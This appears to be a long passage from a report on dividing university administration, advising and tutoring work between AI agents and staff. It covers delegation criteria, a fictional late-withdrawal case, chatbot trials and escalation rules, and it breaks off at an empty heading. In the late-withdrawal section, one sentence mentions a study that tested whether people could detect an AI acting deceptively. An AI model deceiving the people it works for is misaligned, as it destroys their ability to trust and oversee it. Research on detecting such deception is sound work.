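A university cannot always assign a task to whichever of people or AI does it better alone. If only an examiner may award a mark, the relevant comparison is with people working alone, and AI usually helps them. The negative figure matters for tasks that no particular person has to decide, such as sorting incoming forms. Adding an approval step to such tasks may make the results worse and use up staff time. In an MIT Sloan article, Vaccaro advises giving AI the repetitive, high-volume or data-driven sub-tasks and giving people those that need context or emotional intelligence.

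### Five questions before handing over a task

*Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) describes tasks by, among other things, how easily someone can verify the result, whether its effects can be undone, and how serious a failure would be. The surveys add the human relationship. None of this covers authority, which matters in a university because some decisions are valid only if the right person makes them. That gives five questions:

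1. **Can someone check the output?** A clerk can compare an enrolment certificate with the record in seconds, but not a summary with a 40-page file.
2. **Can someone reverse it?** This includes effects outside the database, such as a shift at work that a student gave up because of a wrong date.
3. **What does an error cost, and whom?** The office gets the time saved, while the student usually pays for the mistake. An office that counts only its own costs will delegate too much.
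4. **Does the task need a relationship?** Some conversations work only because the student trusts the person, or will have to face them again.
5. **Does it need legal or academic authority?** A final mark needs an examiner even if an agent would have given the same one.

In practice, the last question comes first. If the answer is yes, a person with that authority decides, and the agent can at most prepare the material. If a task needs a relationship, a person holds the conversation, and the agent can help with arrangements such as booking the room. For everything else, the answers to the first three questions suggest how to divide the work. The agent can take on a whole task if the work is easy to check and reverse and mistakes would do little harm. If only some cases are like that, the agent can handle those and staff the rest. Where a mistake would be serious and hard to undo, having both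 the agent and a person do the work may be worth the extra effort, provided the person can reach an answer independently. Staff should keep work where mistakes would be serious and hard to detect. Better agents may change the answers to the first three questions, but greater accuracy doesn't give an agent the authority to decide.

Teams need to write down how they divide the work, because these arrangements change over time. *HAIF* (2026), a framework for teams that include AI agents, warns that organisations under pressure keep delegating more. It recommends a register of what the team has delegated, how much autonomy the agent has, why, and how well it has performed. Staff should also be able to take a task back without anyone treating it as a failure. The framework expects teams to set aside time for checking, so universities can test a business case by seeing whether it includes that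 time.

### A late withdrawal, step by step

This case and the university's rules are invented. Leila Haddad is taking four courses worth three credits each. In week 11 of a 15-week term, she writes that she has been ill and wants to withdraw from organic chemistry. The deadline was week 9, but an associate dean can allow a late withdrawal on medical grounds. Leila's scholarship requires her to take at least 12 credits.

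| Step | The agent's part | The person's part |
|---|---|---|
| Intake | Collects the course, the dates and how Leila wants to be contacted | Grace Lin, her adviser, takes over if Leila asks or may be at risk |
| Document check | Checks the doctor's letter for a name, a date, a signature and the weeks it covers | Priya Nair in disability services reviews any letter that seems incomplete |
| Effect on aid | Works out what nine credits would do to the scholarship | Tom Reyes in the aid office works it out separately |
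| Recommendation | Assembles a timeline and the relevant rules, with links to the originals | Lin writes the recommendation |
| Decision | None | Helen Marsh, the associate dean, decides |
| Conversation | Finds an appointment | Lin talks to Leila before the decision and after it |

Intake suits an agent because the information is easy to check and correct. The exception is a message that suggests Leila is in danger. The escalation rule should cover even weak signs of danger, since an unnecessary phone call takes Lin ten minutes and missing a necessary one could do far more harm.

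In the document check, the agent can pass a letter but cannot reject one. If it wrongly passes an undated letter, Lin or Marsh can still notice. If it wrongly tells Leila that her letter is invalid, she may give up, and then nobody would learn of the mistake. The agent reports only that the letter is complete and which weeks it covers, without judging whether she was ill enough, so the diagnosis does not have to go to the aid office with the rest of the file.

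The aid calculation is the only step that both the agent and Reyes carry out. If Leila drops the course, she will fall to nine credits and might lose the scholarship. She will rely on the aid figure when she decides, and correcting it in January would not put her back in the course. Reyes therefore works from the scholarship's terms and Leila's enrolment record without looking at the agent's result. Both calculations could still be wrong if the record shows the wrong number of credits, so Lin confirms the four courses with Leila.

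The agent supplies facts that Marsh can trace to their source. It doesn't write "recommend approval" at the top of the file, because Marsh would then read everything below with that answer in mind. Lin writes the recommendation because it depends on things the file may lack, such as whether Leila was keeping up before she fell ill. Marsh decides because the rules give that power to the associate dean. If Marsh is away, the agent reminds her deputy after three working days, and no request is approved or refused because time ran out. Once Marsh signs, fixed automation can enter the withdrawal in the student record system.

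The conversation comes before the decision because splitting work into sub-tasks can leave out the most important question. In another part of their study, Xu and colleagues had the model break questions into sub-tasks and pass the uncertain ones to people. This helped on some questions about long texts but did not help detect deception. Given a conversation in which an AI might be acting deceptively, the model would create sub-tasks about the gardening advice in it, and no one was asked about the deception. Leila's file has the same problem, since every form in it concerns withdrawing and none covers whether she should. With four weeks left, an extension or permission to finish the course next term might save both the credits and the scholarship. Lin can raise these options with Leila, who may tell Lin things she would not put in a form.

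Nearly all of the time saved comes from intake and assembling the file. Chasing documents is a large part of what makes such requests slow.

### Should the paperwork exist at all?

Akhil Bhardwaj, who teaches at the University of Bath's management school, would probably object to dividing work between agents and staff at all. *Universities should not be adopting AI to automate their own absurdities* (Bhardwaj, 2026) argued in October that AI would magnify university bureaucracy and add its own compliance regime, with more policies, forms, trackers and oversight roles, and that academics would do much of the extra work. Bhardwaj's earlier article, *Bureaucracy is putting universities on the wrong track to respond to AI* (2026), calls AI "an accomplice rather than an intruder" because it offers the speed and consistency that bureaucracies already value. The article cites a 2015 KPMG study which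 found that universities were spending over £1.1 billion a year complying with measures to uphold academic standards.

Times Higher Education's *‘Mountain of small things’ killing academia, warns Oxford scholar* (2025) reports a similar complaint about paperwork from the Oxford neurologist Masud Husain, who wrote that needless bureaucracy was keeping academics from their creative work. Iosad takes the opposite view of the remedy in *To survive the funding crisis, UK universities must embrace AI*, and wants universities to automate or augment tasks that staff do every day.

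Bhardwaj is right about the incentive. When a pointless form takes up an hour of a clerk's week, somebody has a reason to get rid of it. Once an agent processes the form for almost nothing, that reason disappears, but students still have to fill it in. So before applying the five questions, a university should ask what would happen if it dropped the step. In Leila's case, it might accept her own statement for a single course and ask for a doctor's letter only when she wants to leave the whole term. That would remove the document check and spare her a doctor's appointment. Moving the deadline from week 9 to week 12 would make her request unnecessary.

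The argument is weaker for the steps that remain. Somebody has to work out the effect on the scholarship because money depends on it. A written reason for the decision protects the next student who asks for the same treatment. The £1.1 billion is the cost of complying with standards and does not measure how much of that work was pointless. Abolishing a rule can take years of committee meetings, and students who fall ill in the meantime still need an answer.

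The register of delegated work, the escalation rules and the second aid calculation are new paperwork of the kind Bhardwaj predicts. A university with several thousand such requests a year could spread this extra work over so many requests that it adds little to each. A university with only twenty should probably simplify the form, give Lin an afternoon a month to handle the requests, and not use an agent.

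## Enquiries, advising and records

A student who asks "Can I drop this class?" may want to know the deadline, hear whether dropping it is a good idea, or have the class dropped. Universities call all three "advising", but giving information, recommending a course of action and committing the university to something require different knowledge and authority.

### From a question to a commitment

*Let's Chat* (Meyer, Page and colleagues, 2026), a study of chatbots in courses at Georgia State University, describes the rules there for dropping or withdrawing from a course. Students can drop a course without penalty in roughly the first two weeks of a semester. After that, they can withdraw until a mid-semester deadline. A withdrawal does not lower their grade average, but it appears on the transcript, and each student is allowed only a limited number.

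The rules for withdrawing from a course are information, and they are the same for everybody. Advice on whether a particular student should withdraw is a recommendation. A withdrawal may be better than a D or an F, but a student who could still get a C might do better to stay. Changing the student's record or promising a result commits the university.

An agent that replies "Yes, you can drop it" has only given information. The student may take this as approval, or may assume that the course has already been dropped and stop attending. A safer reply gives the deadline and adds that the student is still enrolled.

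Several people can make decisions that bind a university during one student's degree. *A Large Language Model-Based Academic Advising Assistant for Engineering Technology Students* (Kuzlu, Jovanovic and Smith, 2026) describes the process at Old Dominion University in Virginia. An adviser meets the student and removes a block on registration. The registration system then rejects any course for which the student lacks a prerequisite. A programme director checks the whole record before the final semester, and the registrar awards the degree. Ordinary software already enforces the prerequisites, but the other steps depend on a person's authority.

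### A chatbot with prepared answers

Georgia State tested its Pounce chatbot in randomised trials that measured student outcomes, not just the quality of its answers. The first, in 2016, tested whether Pounce could reduce "summer melt", when students who plan to start college in the autumn never arrive. From 7,489 admitted students who had agreed to receive texts, the university randomly chose 3,745 to get messages from Pounce between April and August. The rest went through the usual process. Pounce used university records to send reminders only about tasks that a student had not finished.

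Among the 1,948 students who had committed to Georgia State, 84.6% of the control group enrolled. Pounce raised enrolment by 3.3 percentage points, which cut summer melt by about a fifth. It made almost no difference to enrolment among students who had not committed (0.6 points). Committed students in the Pounce group were also about 4 points more likely to submit a final transcript and 6 points more likely to complete loan counselling. First-generation students gained more than others on financial aid tasks, but not on enrolment.

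*Proactive student support* (Nurshatayeva, Page and colleagues, 2020) found that chatbot outreach at another university raised course registration and autumn enrolment among first-generation students by three points each.

Pounce took its answers from a collection that began with about 250 prepared by staff and grew to more than 1,000. When it had no suitable answer, the system emailed the question to admissions staff and texted their reply to the student. About 13.5% of students in the Pounce group sent at least one question that needed a reply from staff. Committed students received an average of 67 messages each, but only about three were automatic answers to their own questions. Much of the benefit may therefore have come from the reminders, though the trial cannot separate their effect from that of the answers.

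Meyer and colleagues later tested the same technology in two large online courses, with 1,568 students in American government and 915 in microeconomics. They randomly assigned about half to receive two or three texts a week about deadlines, missing work and tutoring. The share of students earning an A or B rose by four percentage points, from 61%, but the evidence for this gain is weak, with a p-value of 0.09 after adjusting for the number of grade outcomes tested. The team had also named the final numerical grade and the rate of Ds, Fs and withdrawals as main outcomes in advance, and neither changed significantly across the two courses.

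The effects were much larger for women in microeconomics. Women in the chatbot group finished seven points higher than women in the control group and were 11 percentage points more likely to earn an A or B, while men gained nothing. The result held after statistical correction, but there was no such difference between women and men in the government course. Meyer and colleagues point to research showing that women often underestimate how well they are doing in subjects seen as male, which regular updates might correct. They found no improvement in students' other courses or in the following semester.

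Georgia State University's *Chatbot Launch* announces a further study in first-year maths and English, with Morgan State University and the University of Central Florida. It reports a gain in As and Bs of 5–6 points from the earlier study, but the June 2026 version of that study reports four.

The course chatbot also used prepared answers, and a teaching assistant reviewed every reply daily. After the pilot, the review typically took less than two hours a week. A language model writes a new answer each time, so it can handle unexpected questions, but its answers can contain unchecked mistakes. The trials are good evidence for well-timed reminders supported by staff, but they do not show that a language-model agent working alone would have the same effect.

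### How well language models handle the rules

University chatbots often use retrieval-augmented generation, in which software searches the university's documents for passages similar to the question and a language model writes an answer from them. In *Unjamming Deferrals*, Farinas, Garcia and colleagues (2026) tested an assistant of this kind, JAMN Bot, on 43 questions about exam deferrals. The bot's policies were a simplified version of those at MacEwan University in Canada.

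Three people scored each answer from 0 to 2 on whether the documents supported it and whether it was correct. On the ten questions about the deferral policy itself, the bot's small language model scored 2.0 for support but 1.37 for correctness. So an answer can be supported by the official policy and still mislead a student, for instance by leaving out a condition.

The choice of model mattered, but a larger one was not always better. Farinas and colleagues gave the same passages to seven models, and GPT-5.4 came first with an average of 1.83 across the two measures. GPT-5.4 also did the scoring, but two other models also ranked it first. DeepSeek V4 Pro averaged 1.64, while the much smaller Llama 3.3 70B averaged 1.77. Farinas and colleagues attribute such results to the scoring, which penalised answers that went beyond the documents. Most of the seven did worst on questions that were outside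 the policies or designed to trip them up, where GPT-5.4 averaged 1.54. For two of those questions, the search failed to return the privacy policy that applied, a problem that a better model cannot make up for.

Universities should be careful about letting AI grade these systems. GPT-5.4 gave JAMN Bot's small model 1.44 for correctness, while human raters gave it 1.24. Average scores can also hide serious errors. *Bias-Aware AI Chatbot for Engineering Advising* reports a mean accuracy score of 9.76, apparently out of 10, for a University of Maryland chatbot (2025), but a chatbot with that average could still give some students the wrong deadline.

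Student satisfaction can't replace checking the answers that students receive. In the University of Cincinnati's *Students prefer AI chatbots, until they know it is one* (2026), a small group of nursing students compared answers from a professor, a graduate assistant and a chatbot. Their preference depended partly on whether they knew who or what had written each answer.

### Asking the same question again

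Two students with the same question should get the same rule. Gupta, Bhatia and Li (2026), in *Agentic Systems Need Multi-Run Evaluation*, tested this kind of consistency in an agent that answers questions about company software. They asked it 739 questions ten times each. The agent found the right page at least once for 69.4% of the questions, but all ten times for only 50.9%. For nearly one question in five, it found the page in some runs but not others. Some of its answers may still have been right when it missed the page, because another page can contain the same information.

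Gupta and colleagues compared an agent that chose its own searches with a simpler system that searched only once. Both found the right page about 62% of the time. The agent's answers were more complete (97% against 74%), but the documents supported a smaller share of its claims (83% against 96%). The simpler system may be the better choice for a question about the deadline for dropping a course.

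Nobody has shown that university agents vary by the same amount, but an office can easily find out by asking each of its test questions ten times. It also needs to check the answers against the rules, because a model can repeat the same mistake. In *Comparing Large Language Models on Scrum Certification-Style Questions* (2026), models' overall scores varied by no more than 1.6 percentage points across five runs, but according to the paper, a model with such stable scores may still be consistently wrong on particular questions.

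### Recommending courses

Planning a degree is partly a logic problem, and language models are not the best tool for that part. *KnowPlan* (Cao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested several planning systems on the same degree rules and 1,000 requests from simulated students. A language model working alone broke at least one hard requirement in 26.5% of cases. It got most prerequisites right but often broke workload limits or rules against combining certain courses.

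In the team's own system, the language model only interpreted the student's request. A constraint solver, a program that searches for a schedule satisfying every rule, then built the plan, and none of its plans broke a requirement. *Aurora* (2026) describes an adviser that also checks courses against formal rules. Its precision and recall were 0.81–0.83, so roughly one in five recommended courses did not match the reference answers. The language model alone scored close to zero and often proposed courses the student could not take or that did not exist.

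Turning a university's catalogue into rules that a solver can use is the harder job. In a sample from 100 universities, KnowPlan captured the meaning of prerequisites correctly only about 78% of the time. The system does not certify a plan if a policy contains an exception that the software cannot represent. Kuzlu and colleagues' prototype at Old Dominion uses a small language model for scheduling, and its rule engine is still only planned. The results from Cao and colleagues suggest building the rule engine first.

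A plan can satisfy every rule and still be bad advice. For example, a student who wants to drop chemistry may be struggling because of a night job, which a new timetable would not solve. Jiang, Haroon and colleagues (2025), in *AdvisorX*, asked eight advisers at a private American university to review an AI system's draft replies to four set questions. The advisers rated their willingness to delegate at 4.12 out of 5 when the documents answered the question directly, but at 2.88 when the student might fail a course. Most thought the draft for that student was accurate but still wanted to reply themselves. One adviser wanted to find out what had gone wrong during the semester before discussing the rules.

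Reviewing every draft also takes time, and one adviser said that if every response needed checking, "it didn't help me at all". Jiang and colleagues suggest letting the system answer routine questions directly and leaving the rest to advisers. OpenAI's guidance on student services is more cautious and leaves decisions, approvals and communication with students to staff. Jiang and colleagues' approach is more practical for questions about a published deadline, provided that someone regularly checks a sample of the answers. For recommendations, an agent can compare possible schedules before the meeting, as Nicole Engelbert of Oracle proposed to the Center for Digital Education, and the adviser can then discuss them with the student.

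### Transcripts and aid enquiries

The most striking deployment figures come from records work. The Illinois Institute of Technology processes transcripts in one day, using a system that takes them in, converts international grades and passes the results to the software that manages contact with applicants. At Highline College, contacts about aid status (emails, phone calls and visits) fell by 75%. Neither processing transcripts nor reporting aid status needs an agent. A status tracker, for example, can read a database field and show that the office is waiting for a tax form.

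The Illinois figure measures speed, not whether the system converted the grades correctly. At Highline, students may have stopped calling because the tracker answered their question, or because it showed "pending" and they gave up. Staffing, the number of applicants or the forms may also have changed in the same year, and a before-and-after comparison cannot separate these changes from the effect of the software.

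The Georgia State course trial shows how misleading a comparison without random assignment can be. Students who replied to the chatbot finished about 8.5 points higher than those who never did, after adjusting for their backgrounds. In the randomised comparison, the estimated effect of being assigned the chatbot was only about 1.8 points and was not statistically significant. The gap between the two results is probably because students who answer texts also do more of their coursework.

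Similar caution applies to EDUCAUSE Review's *Using AI to Help Students Learn "How to College"*, in which Wayne State University credits its chatbot with helping to raise enrolment by 14.6%. In the 2016 Pounce trial, the 3.3-point gain meant about 4% more enrolments among committed students. Wayne State's chatbot may have been better, but its figure could also include the effects of other changes.

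An office that wants better evidence could introduce the software for a random half of its cases and compare error rates as well as waiting times. Staff could recheck 200 transcript conversions by hand and measure how soon students receive financial aid. Many projects start with easier measures. Campus Technology's *How AI Is Transforming Student Housing Operations at Sacramento State* (2026) reports that the university's housing office was still judging success by staff comfort and efficiency.

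### When to hand a case to a person

An agent needs escalation rules before it starts answering students. Each rule should have a trigger the software can detect and should name the person or office that takes over. The rules below are a reasonable starting point, but they are not a tested standard.

| Situation | Trigger | What the agent may do | Who takes over |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing records | A necessary field is empty, or two systems disagree | List what is missing, without deciding the case | Registrar's office |
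| Exception to policy | The student asks for a waiver, or the rule leaves room for discretion | Give the procedure and collect documents | The person named in the rule |
| Money | The answer could affect a bill, aid or a scholarship | Give the published rule and a contact, but no final amount | Aid office or student accounts |
| Distress or harm | The student mentions self-harm, violence or abuse, or seems unable to cope | Stop routine questions, show emergency contacts and alert staff | A trained person on duty |

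When records are missing, the agent should not assume what they would show. If it cannot see a student's transfer credits, it can explain the prerequisite but should not tell the student that they have not met it. Exceptions need a person because the written rule does not settle them, as with the late withdrawal in the previous section.

Students' money problems often affect other things as well. During the Georgia State course trial, a student texted that the university had dropped them from the course for not paying tuition. The chatbot correctly sent a link to student financial services, but the student also needed help with the course. The teaching assistant added that the professor could give the student access to the online textbook while they sorted out the payment, so that they would not fall behind.

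There is very little direct evidence on disclosures of distress. The failing student in Jiang and colleagues' study is a related case, but their questions did not include a disclosure of self-harm or abuse. Georgia State's teaching assistant usually checked flagged messages one to three times a day, which is fine for a question about an assignment but far too slow for a student who writes at midnight that they are in danger. A university that runs an agent overnight needs someone on duty overnight, or at least an immediate connection to a crisis service that has agreed to take such cases.

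Keywords will miss some of these messages, such as "I won't be a problem for anyone after Friday", so the software should also use a model to look for signs of danger. Students should always have a visible way to reach a person. If a student reports an assault, staff may have a legal duty to act, so the university must decide in advance who receives the report. The agent should not investigate or promise confidentiality.

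Whenever an agent escalates a case to a person, that person should receive the conversation so that the student does not have to repeat a painful story. The case should stay open until that person closes it. An automatic message that "someone will be in touch" is useless unless someone is assigned to contact the student.

A university also needs to know how many cases the rules miss. The tests of JAMN Bot, AdvisorX and KnowPlan used set questions or simulated students, so they do not show how often a working agent hands real students to staff. Even that rate would not show how many cases were missed. Suppose 500 of 10,000 enquiries need a person and the agent passes on 800, including 400 of the 500. The escalation rate is 8%, but 100 enquiries that needed a person did not reach one. Staff can find such cases only by reading a sample of the conversations that the agent handled alone.

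### Why confidence is not enough

In Xu and colleagues' experiment, described in the previous section, a model's confidence was a poor guide to which questions people should answer. Having the agent hand over a case whenever its confidence is low would be simpler, but staff might then get the wrong cases.

JAMN Bot was supposed to refuse a question if none of its documents had a similarity score of at least 0.3, but the lowest score in the tests was 0.505, so this rule never triggered. A passage can cover roughly the same subject as a question without answering it. Georgia State's course chatbot had a related problem in its pilot, often mistaking questions about coursework deadlines for questions about university deadlines. In the later trials, the teaching assistant reviewed even the replies that the software rated as good matches.

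An agent may also give a confident answer because it lacks a relevant fact. For example, it can give the correct deadline for dropping a course without any information that the student would lose their visa by going part-time. Hedging the answer with "may" does not solve this. Some advisers in Jiang and colleagues' study marked hedged drafts as incorrect, and when the documents did not contain an answer, advisers preferred the system to decline to give one.

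Confidence also leaves out the cost of a mistake. Let *p* be the probability that the agent's answer is right, *L* the cost of a wrong answer and *c* the cost of having a person handle the case. If the person would get it right, handing over is worthwhile when

(1 − *p*)*L* > *c*.

Suppose it costs $10 in staff time for a person to handle an enquiry. An answer about a $2,000 scholarship that is 99% likely to be right has an expected error cost of $20, so a person should handle it. An answer about a room number that is only 80% likely to be right might have an expected error cost of $1, so the agent can give it. A rule that escalates every answer below 95% confidence would wrongly leave the scholarship question to the agent and send the room question to a person.

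Low confidence is still a useful extra reason to involve a person, but the other rules should apply however confident the agent is. For example, a question about an unpaid tuition bill goes to student accounts either way.

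## Tutoring and feedback

A student stuck on supply and demand at midnight can ask an AI tutor and get an answer directly. If the student has written an essay, AI software can instead suggest comments to the TA, who sends, rewrites or deletes them. This lets the TA catch bad comments before the student reads them, but it takes some of the TA's time. Most systems that researchers have tested in universities are simpler than agents because they answer or draft without taking further steps. An agent that tutors or drafts feedback would raise the same questions about whether someone should check its work first and how much time that would take.

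### A tutor that few students used

In 2025 the University of Maryland planned to give all 40,000 of its students a chatbot that answers questions from their course materials. Barshay (2026) reports in *Same researcher, opposite results* that the provost first asked Jing Liu, an education researcher at the university, to study it. That autumn, Liu randomly chose 15 of 30 instructors to add the chatbot to their classes. The other 15 taught the same or similar courses without it.

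*The Effects of Course-Integrated AI Tutoring on Student Performance and Engagement* (Liu, Sweet and colleagues, 2026) covers 2,379 students. Among sections of the same course, access to an AI tutor built into the course lowered final grades by 0.37 standard deviations, enough to move a student from the middle of the class to about the 36th percentile. Participation in online activities such as quizzes, discussions and assignments fell by 0.90 standard deviations. A conference version, *The Effects of Access to a Course-Integrated AI Tutor on Student Performance*, reports a smaller and less certain drop in grades of 0.29 standard deviations across all the courses. The estimated loss was more than twice as large for first-generation students as for others.

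The tutor ran on GPT-4o, by then an old model. Instructors chose which course materials it could search and whether it gave direct answers, the default, or guided students towards them. About 74% of requests were for information, explanations or solutions, and 11% were for practice or test preparation. Fewer than 1% asked for feedback on the student's own work.

In *AI tutoring lowers student performance and engagement. Or does it?*, the education professor Brendan Bartanen (2026) doubts that these results show much about tutoring. He cites the study's own figures, which show that only about 15% of students with access ever used the tutor, and about 40% of those had a single session. Only two instructors ended the term with the guiding mode switched on.

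A rough calculation supports Bartanen. If the whole effect came from using the tutor, and 15% of students in the matched sections used it, each user would have lost about 2.5 standard deviations (0.37/0.15). That would move an average student into the bottom 1% of the class, which is implausible for a chatbot that many people opened only once. The University of Maryland's *Fall 2025 AI Research Study* also states that the findings held for students who had access to the tutor but never used it.

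Something else about those sections must therefore explain most of the drop. The official chatbot may have made students feel that AI was acceptable, so they used ChatGPT for their coursework. The two groups of instructors may also have differed by chance, for example in how strictly they marked, which is a real risk with only 15 in each group. If quizzes count towards the grade, students who skip them get lower grades even if they have learned just as much. The trial is good evidence that giving students access to a chatbot does not by itself improve their grades, but weak evidence that AI tutoring harms the students who receive it.

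### Trials with better results

Kestin, Miller and colleagues (2025), in *AI tutoring outperforms in-class active learning*, compared an AI tutor with a well-taught class. Nearly 200 Harvard students took part in autumn 2023 (Harvard Gazette, 2024). One group attended an active learning class, in which students work on problems with an instructor's guidance, while the other took a matching lesson at home with the tutor. The groups swapped the following week. Students learned more with the tutor, in less time.

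The Harvard tutor had much more specific instructions than Maryland's. It took students through particular physics lessons, using prompts full of course content, according to an economics lecturer's blog post, *AI tutoring vs. active learning in physics* (2025). The post also quotes the team's view that the tutor should not replace in-person teaching.

In *AI Tutoring Enhances Student Learning Without Crowding Out Reading Effort*, Fischer, Rau and Rilke (2025) gave some of 334 university students an AI tutor alongside a textbook while they prepared for a test. Students with the tutor scored 0.23 standard deviations higher than those with only the textbook.

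*Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities* (Li, Bray and colleagues, 2026) provides the strongest evidence for AI in ordinary courses. The researchers recruited 42 instructors of applied subjects such as statistics and data analysis, who taught about 7,200 students in 55 classes. Each instructor proposed a way of using AI in their class. The researchers then randomly chose which classes would start immediately and which would wait a term, and compared each class with the same instructor's earlier terms. Some instructors built coaches that asked students questions instead of giving answers. Others built practice tutors, role-plays with simulated stakeholders, or tools for finding course material, and many combined several of these.

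Exam scores rose by 0.32 standard deviations, enough to move a median student to about the 63rd percentile. The 95% confidence interval runs from 0.06 to 0.59, so the true effect could be tiny, very large or somewhere in between. Li and colleagues detected no change in engagement or course evaluations.

They also excluded ten classes whose exams did not reliably prevent students from using AI. This was sensible, but they had not planned it in advance, and other exclusions reduced the sample further. The instructors may have been unusual too. An instructor who designs a coach has to think about what students get wrong, which may also improve their lectures.

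Current AI models can apparently also tutor students for a test about as well as people can. *StudentBench* (2026) compared AI and human tutors on students preparing for the GRE, an admissions test for graduate school, and found equivalent learning gains. Each AI tutor needed only two prompts, one for planning the lesson and one for teaching it.

### Why the results differ

Another trial helps to explain the disagreement. *Generative AI alone may not be enough* (2025) compared two groups in a mathematical proof course, one of which got an AI tutor earlier than the other. The table lists it with the other course and classroom trials, with effects in standard deviations (SD) where available.

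| Trial | Length | How students came to use AI | Measure | Result with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | One semester | By choice; about 15% did | Final grades | 0.37 SD lower |
| Kestin and colleagues | Two lessons | As one of the two lessons | Tests before and after the lesson | Higher |
| Fischer and colleagues | 25 minutes | In a study session | Test | 0.23 SD higher |
| *Generative AI alone may not be enough* | Part of a semester | While doing homework | Homework and midterm | Homework higher, midterm unchanged |
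| Li and colleagues | Full terms | In tools designed for the class | Supervised exams | 0.32 SD higher |

The most obvious difference is whether students used the tutor. Barshay describes a "five-percent problem" in educational software, where only about 5% of students use a product as directed. Short experiments avoid this by setting aside time for students to use the tutor. The problem partly remained in Li and colleagues' study, where one instructor found that some students used the tool a lot and the rest used it once.

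Short trials have the opposite weakness, because a test right after a lesson cannot measure what students will remember at the end of term. But the length of the study does not explain why Maryland's grades fell, since Li and colleagues also followed classes for full terms and found gains.

A university testing an AI tutor needs an exam that students take without AI, since the tutor can raise homework scores by supplying the answers. In the course on mathematical proof, students with the tutor averaged 99.6% on homework, against 96.6% for those without it, but did no better on the midterm.

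Tutor behaviour is harder to judge. Maryland's tutor mostly gave direct answers, whereas most instructors in Li and colleagues' trial made students attempt a problem or explain their reasoning first. Liu and colleagues cite earlier research in which general-purpose AI improved students' work while they had it but weakened their later work without it. They also cite evidence that safeguards designed for teaching can reduce this harm. However, making students wait for help does not always improve learning. Fischer and colleagues found that students with unrestricted access to a tutor did better than those who had to read on their own first.

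Li and colleagues' trial was too small to show which designs worked best, so a university hoping for similar gains should copy the whole arrangement, in which instructors design the tool, test it and build it into the course. Testing takes effort. One instructor never released an agent because its answers were not accurate enough and there was no time to fix it. Another changed the prompt several times, but the tool kept answering the discussion questions for students.

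### Drafts for teaching assistants

A person can also check every message before a student sees it. In *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025), a team from Google and the education company Eedi tested this with 165 pupils in five British secondary schools. An AI model drafted each message in an online maths tutorial, and a human tutor revised it until they were happy to send it. Pupils taught this way then solved 66.2% of new problems on later topics, compared with 60.7% for those whose tutors worked without AI. The result is promising, but the trial was small and Google makes the model.

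The evidence is better for written feedback, where a TA has more time to check a draft. In *AI-Mediated Feedback Improves Student Revisions*, Lu, Ju and colleagues (2026) tested a system called FeedbackWriter in an introductory economics course with 354 students and 11 TAs. For each item in the instructor's marking guide, the system finds the relevant sentences in the essay, checks whether the student has covered the point, and drafts a comment. The TA can adopt, edit or dismiss each suggestion. The box for the final comment starts empty, so the TA has to decide what goes in it.

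One assignment asked students to analyse a policy affecting almond milk as tastes shifted towards oat milk. If a student discussed only oat milk, FeedbackWriter might suggest asking how the two products are related in consumers' choices, which points out the omission without giving the answer.

TAs used FeedbackWriter for a random half of the students on the first of two assignments and wrote comments without it for the rest. The groups swapped for the second assignment. TAs had the same marking guide and collection of past comments in both conditions, so Lu and colleagues compared TAs using FeedbackWriter with TAs who were already reasonably well equipped. TAs commented on 1,366 essays over the semester.

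Students who received the AI-assisted comments wrote revisions that were 0.50 standard deviations better. The gain was larger when TAs adopted more of the suggestions, but TAs may have adopted more when the suggestions were good. TAs found the suggestions generally accurate and said the suggestions helped them notice errors they had missed. Their opinion is weaker evidence of accuracy than an independent check, because people who see a machine's judgement first tend to accept it.

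Mahinpei, Dean and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance for Discretionary Work*, tested whether AI would lead TAs to comment on students' answers when comments were optional. Their trial involved 11 TAs and 88 students in an advanced machine learning course at Princeton. TAs graded each answer first, and the software then showed them a draft comment for a random selection of answers.

Teaching assistants gave feedback 10.8 percentage points more often when they had an AI draft, and their comments were about 40 characters longer. Among the comments they rated, students found those written with and without a draft equally useful. Expert reviewers generally preferred the AI-assisted comments because they were more specific.

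The TAs did not save time. They spent about as long on each comment as before, and because they wrote more comments, the feedback stage took 10.6 seconds longer per answer, or about three extra hours for every 1,000 answers with a draft. In interviews, TAs said they used the drafts to get started, check their reading of an answer, or improve the tone of something they already wanted to write. They still had to verify and finish each comment. TAs gave feedback less often as the semester went on, with or without drafts, but the gap between the two conditions remained.

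Neither trial shows that students learned more in any lasting way. Lu and colleagues tested students after they submitted their revisions and found no difference between the two conditions. A student who reads "Who is bearing the burden of the tax?" can add a sentence about producers without being able to apply the idea to another tax. Students with better revisions scored higher on the test, but strong students tend to do well at both. A final exam could not have shown a difference between the two conditions, because every student had received both kinds of feedback by then. The Princeton researchers measured usefulness and quality but did not measure learning.

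### Does delegation free time for mentoring?

These tools may not give staff more time for students, although people often justify them that way and the workers in Shao and colleagues' survey mostly wanted automation for a similar reason. The Princeton trial shows why. When a task is optional or often done badly for lack of time, making it easier leads people to do more of it. Students who want comments on their work benefit, but staff gain no extra time for mentoring.

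A university could protect the time by removing a task. Duchi, Hartog and Sun (2026), in *What's Old Is New*, tested something like this in a Stanford probability course, without using AI to free the time. Staff stopped marking homework for a random half of the class and instead met those students for 50 minutes a week in groups of four. Each student solved a new variant of a homework problem at the board, without notes. The other students had their homework marked and could attend weekly sessions.

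Students in the tutorials scored 14.9 percentage points higher on the midterm and 11.4 points higher on the final. This is a large improvement, although the analysis covered only 66 students in a single course, and some of the gain may have come from spending more time with staff.

AI-assisted feedback would free only a small part of the teaching time such a scheme needs. In the FeedbackWriter course, 354 students would need 89 groups of four, or about 74 hours of teaching a week before any preparation. If the software saved ten minutes on each of the 1,366 essays, a generous assumption given the Princeton result, it would free about 228 hours over the semester, enough for three weeks of tutorials. Duchi and colleagues estimate that tutorials need fewer than four students for each weekly hour of TA time. They put the ratio at 1.5–2.0 at Stanford and roughly 3.0–4.0 at several large public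 universities, so some universities would struggle to run tutorials even if TAs did no marking.

AI tutors might free more of an instructor's time, but partly by reducing contact with students. Maryland students who used the tutor were more likely than classmates who didn't to report asking instructors fewer questions and sending them fewer messages. About a quarter of the instructors Li and colleagues interviewed said students had changed how they used human help. One reported fewer emails about course logistics and fewer visits to office hours.

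Fewer emails are a benefit, but fewer visits also have a drawback, because a student who comes to ask about question 3 may stay to talk about graduate school or mention that they are thinking of leaving. If no one comes to office hours, the instructor cannot use the free time for mentoring. A department that wants mentoring therefore has to schedule it and invite students, especially those who would not come unprompted. It also has to resist using the saved hours to employ fewer TAs.

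### What instructors learn from student work

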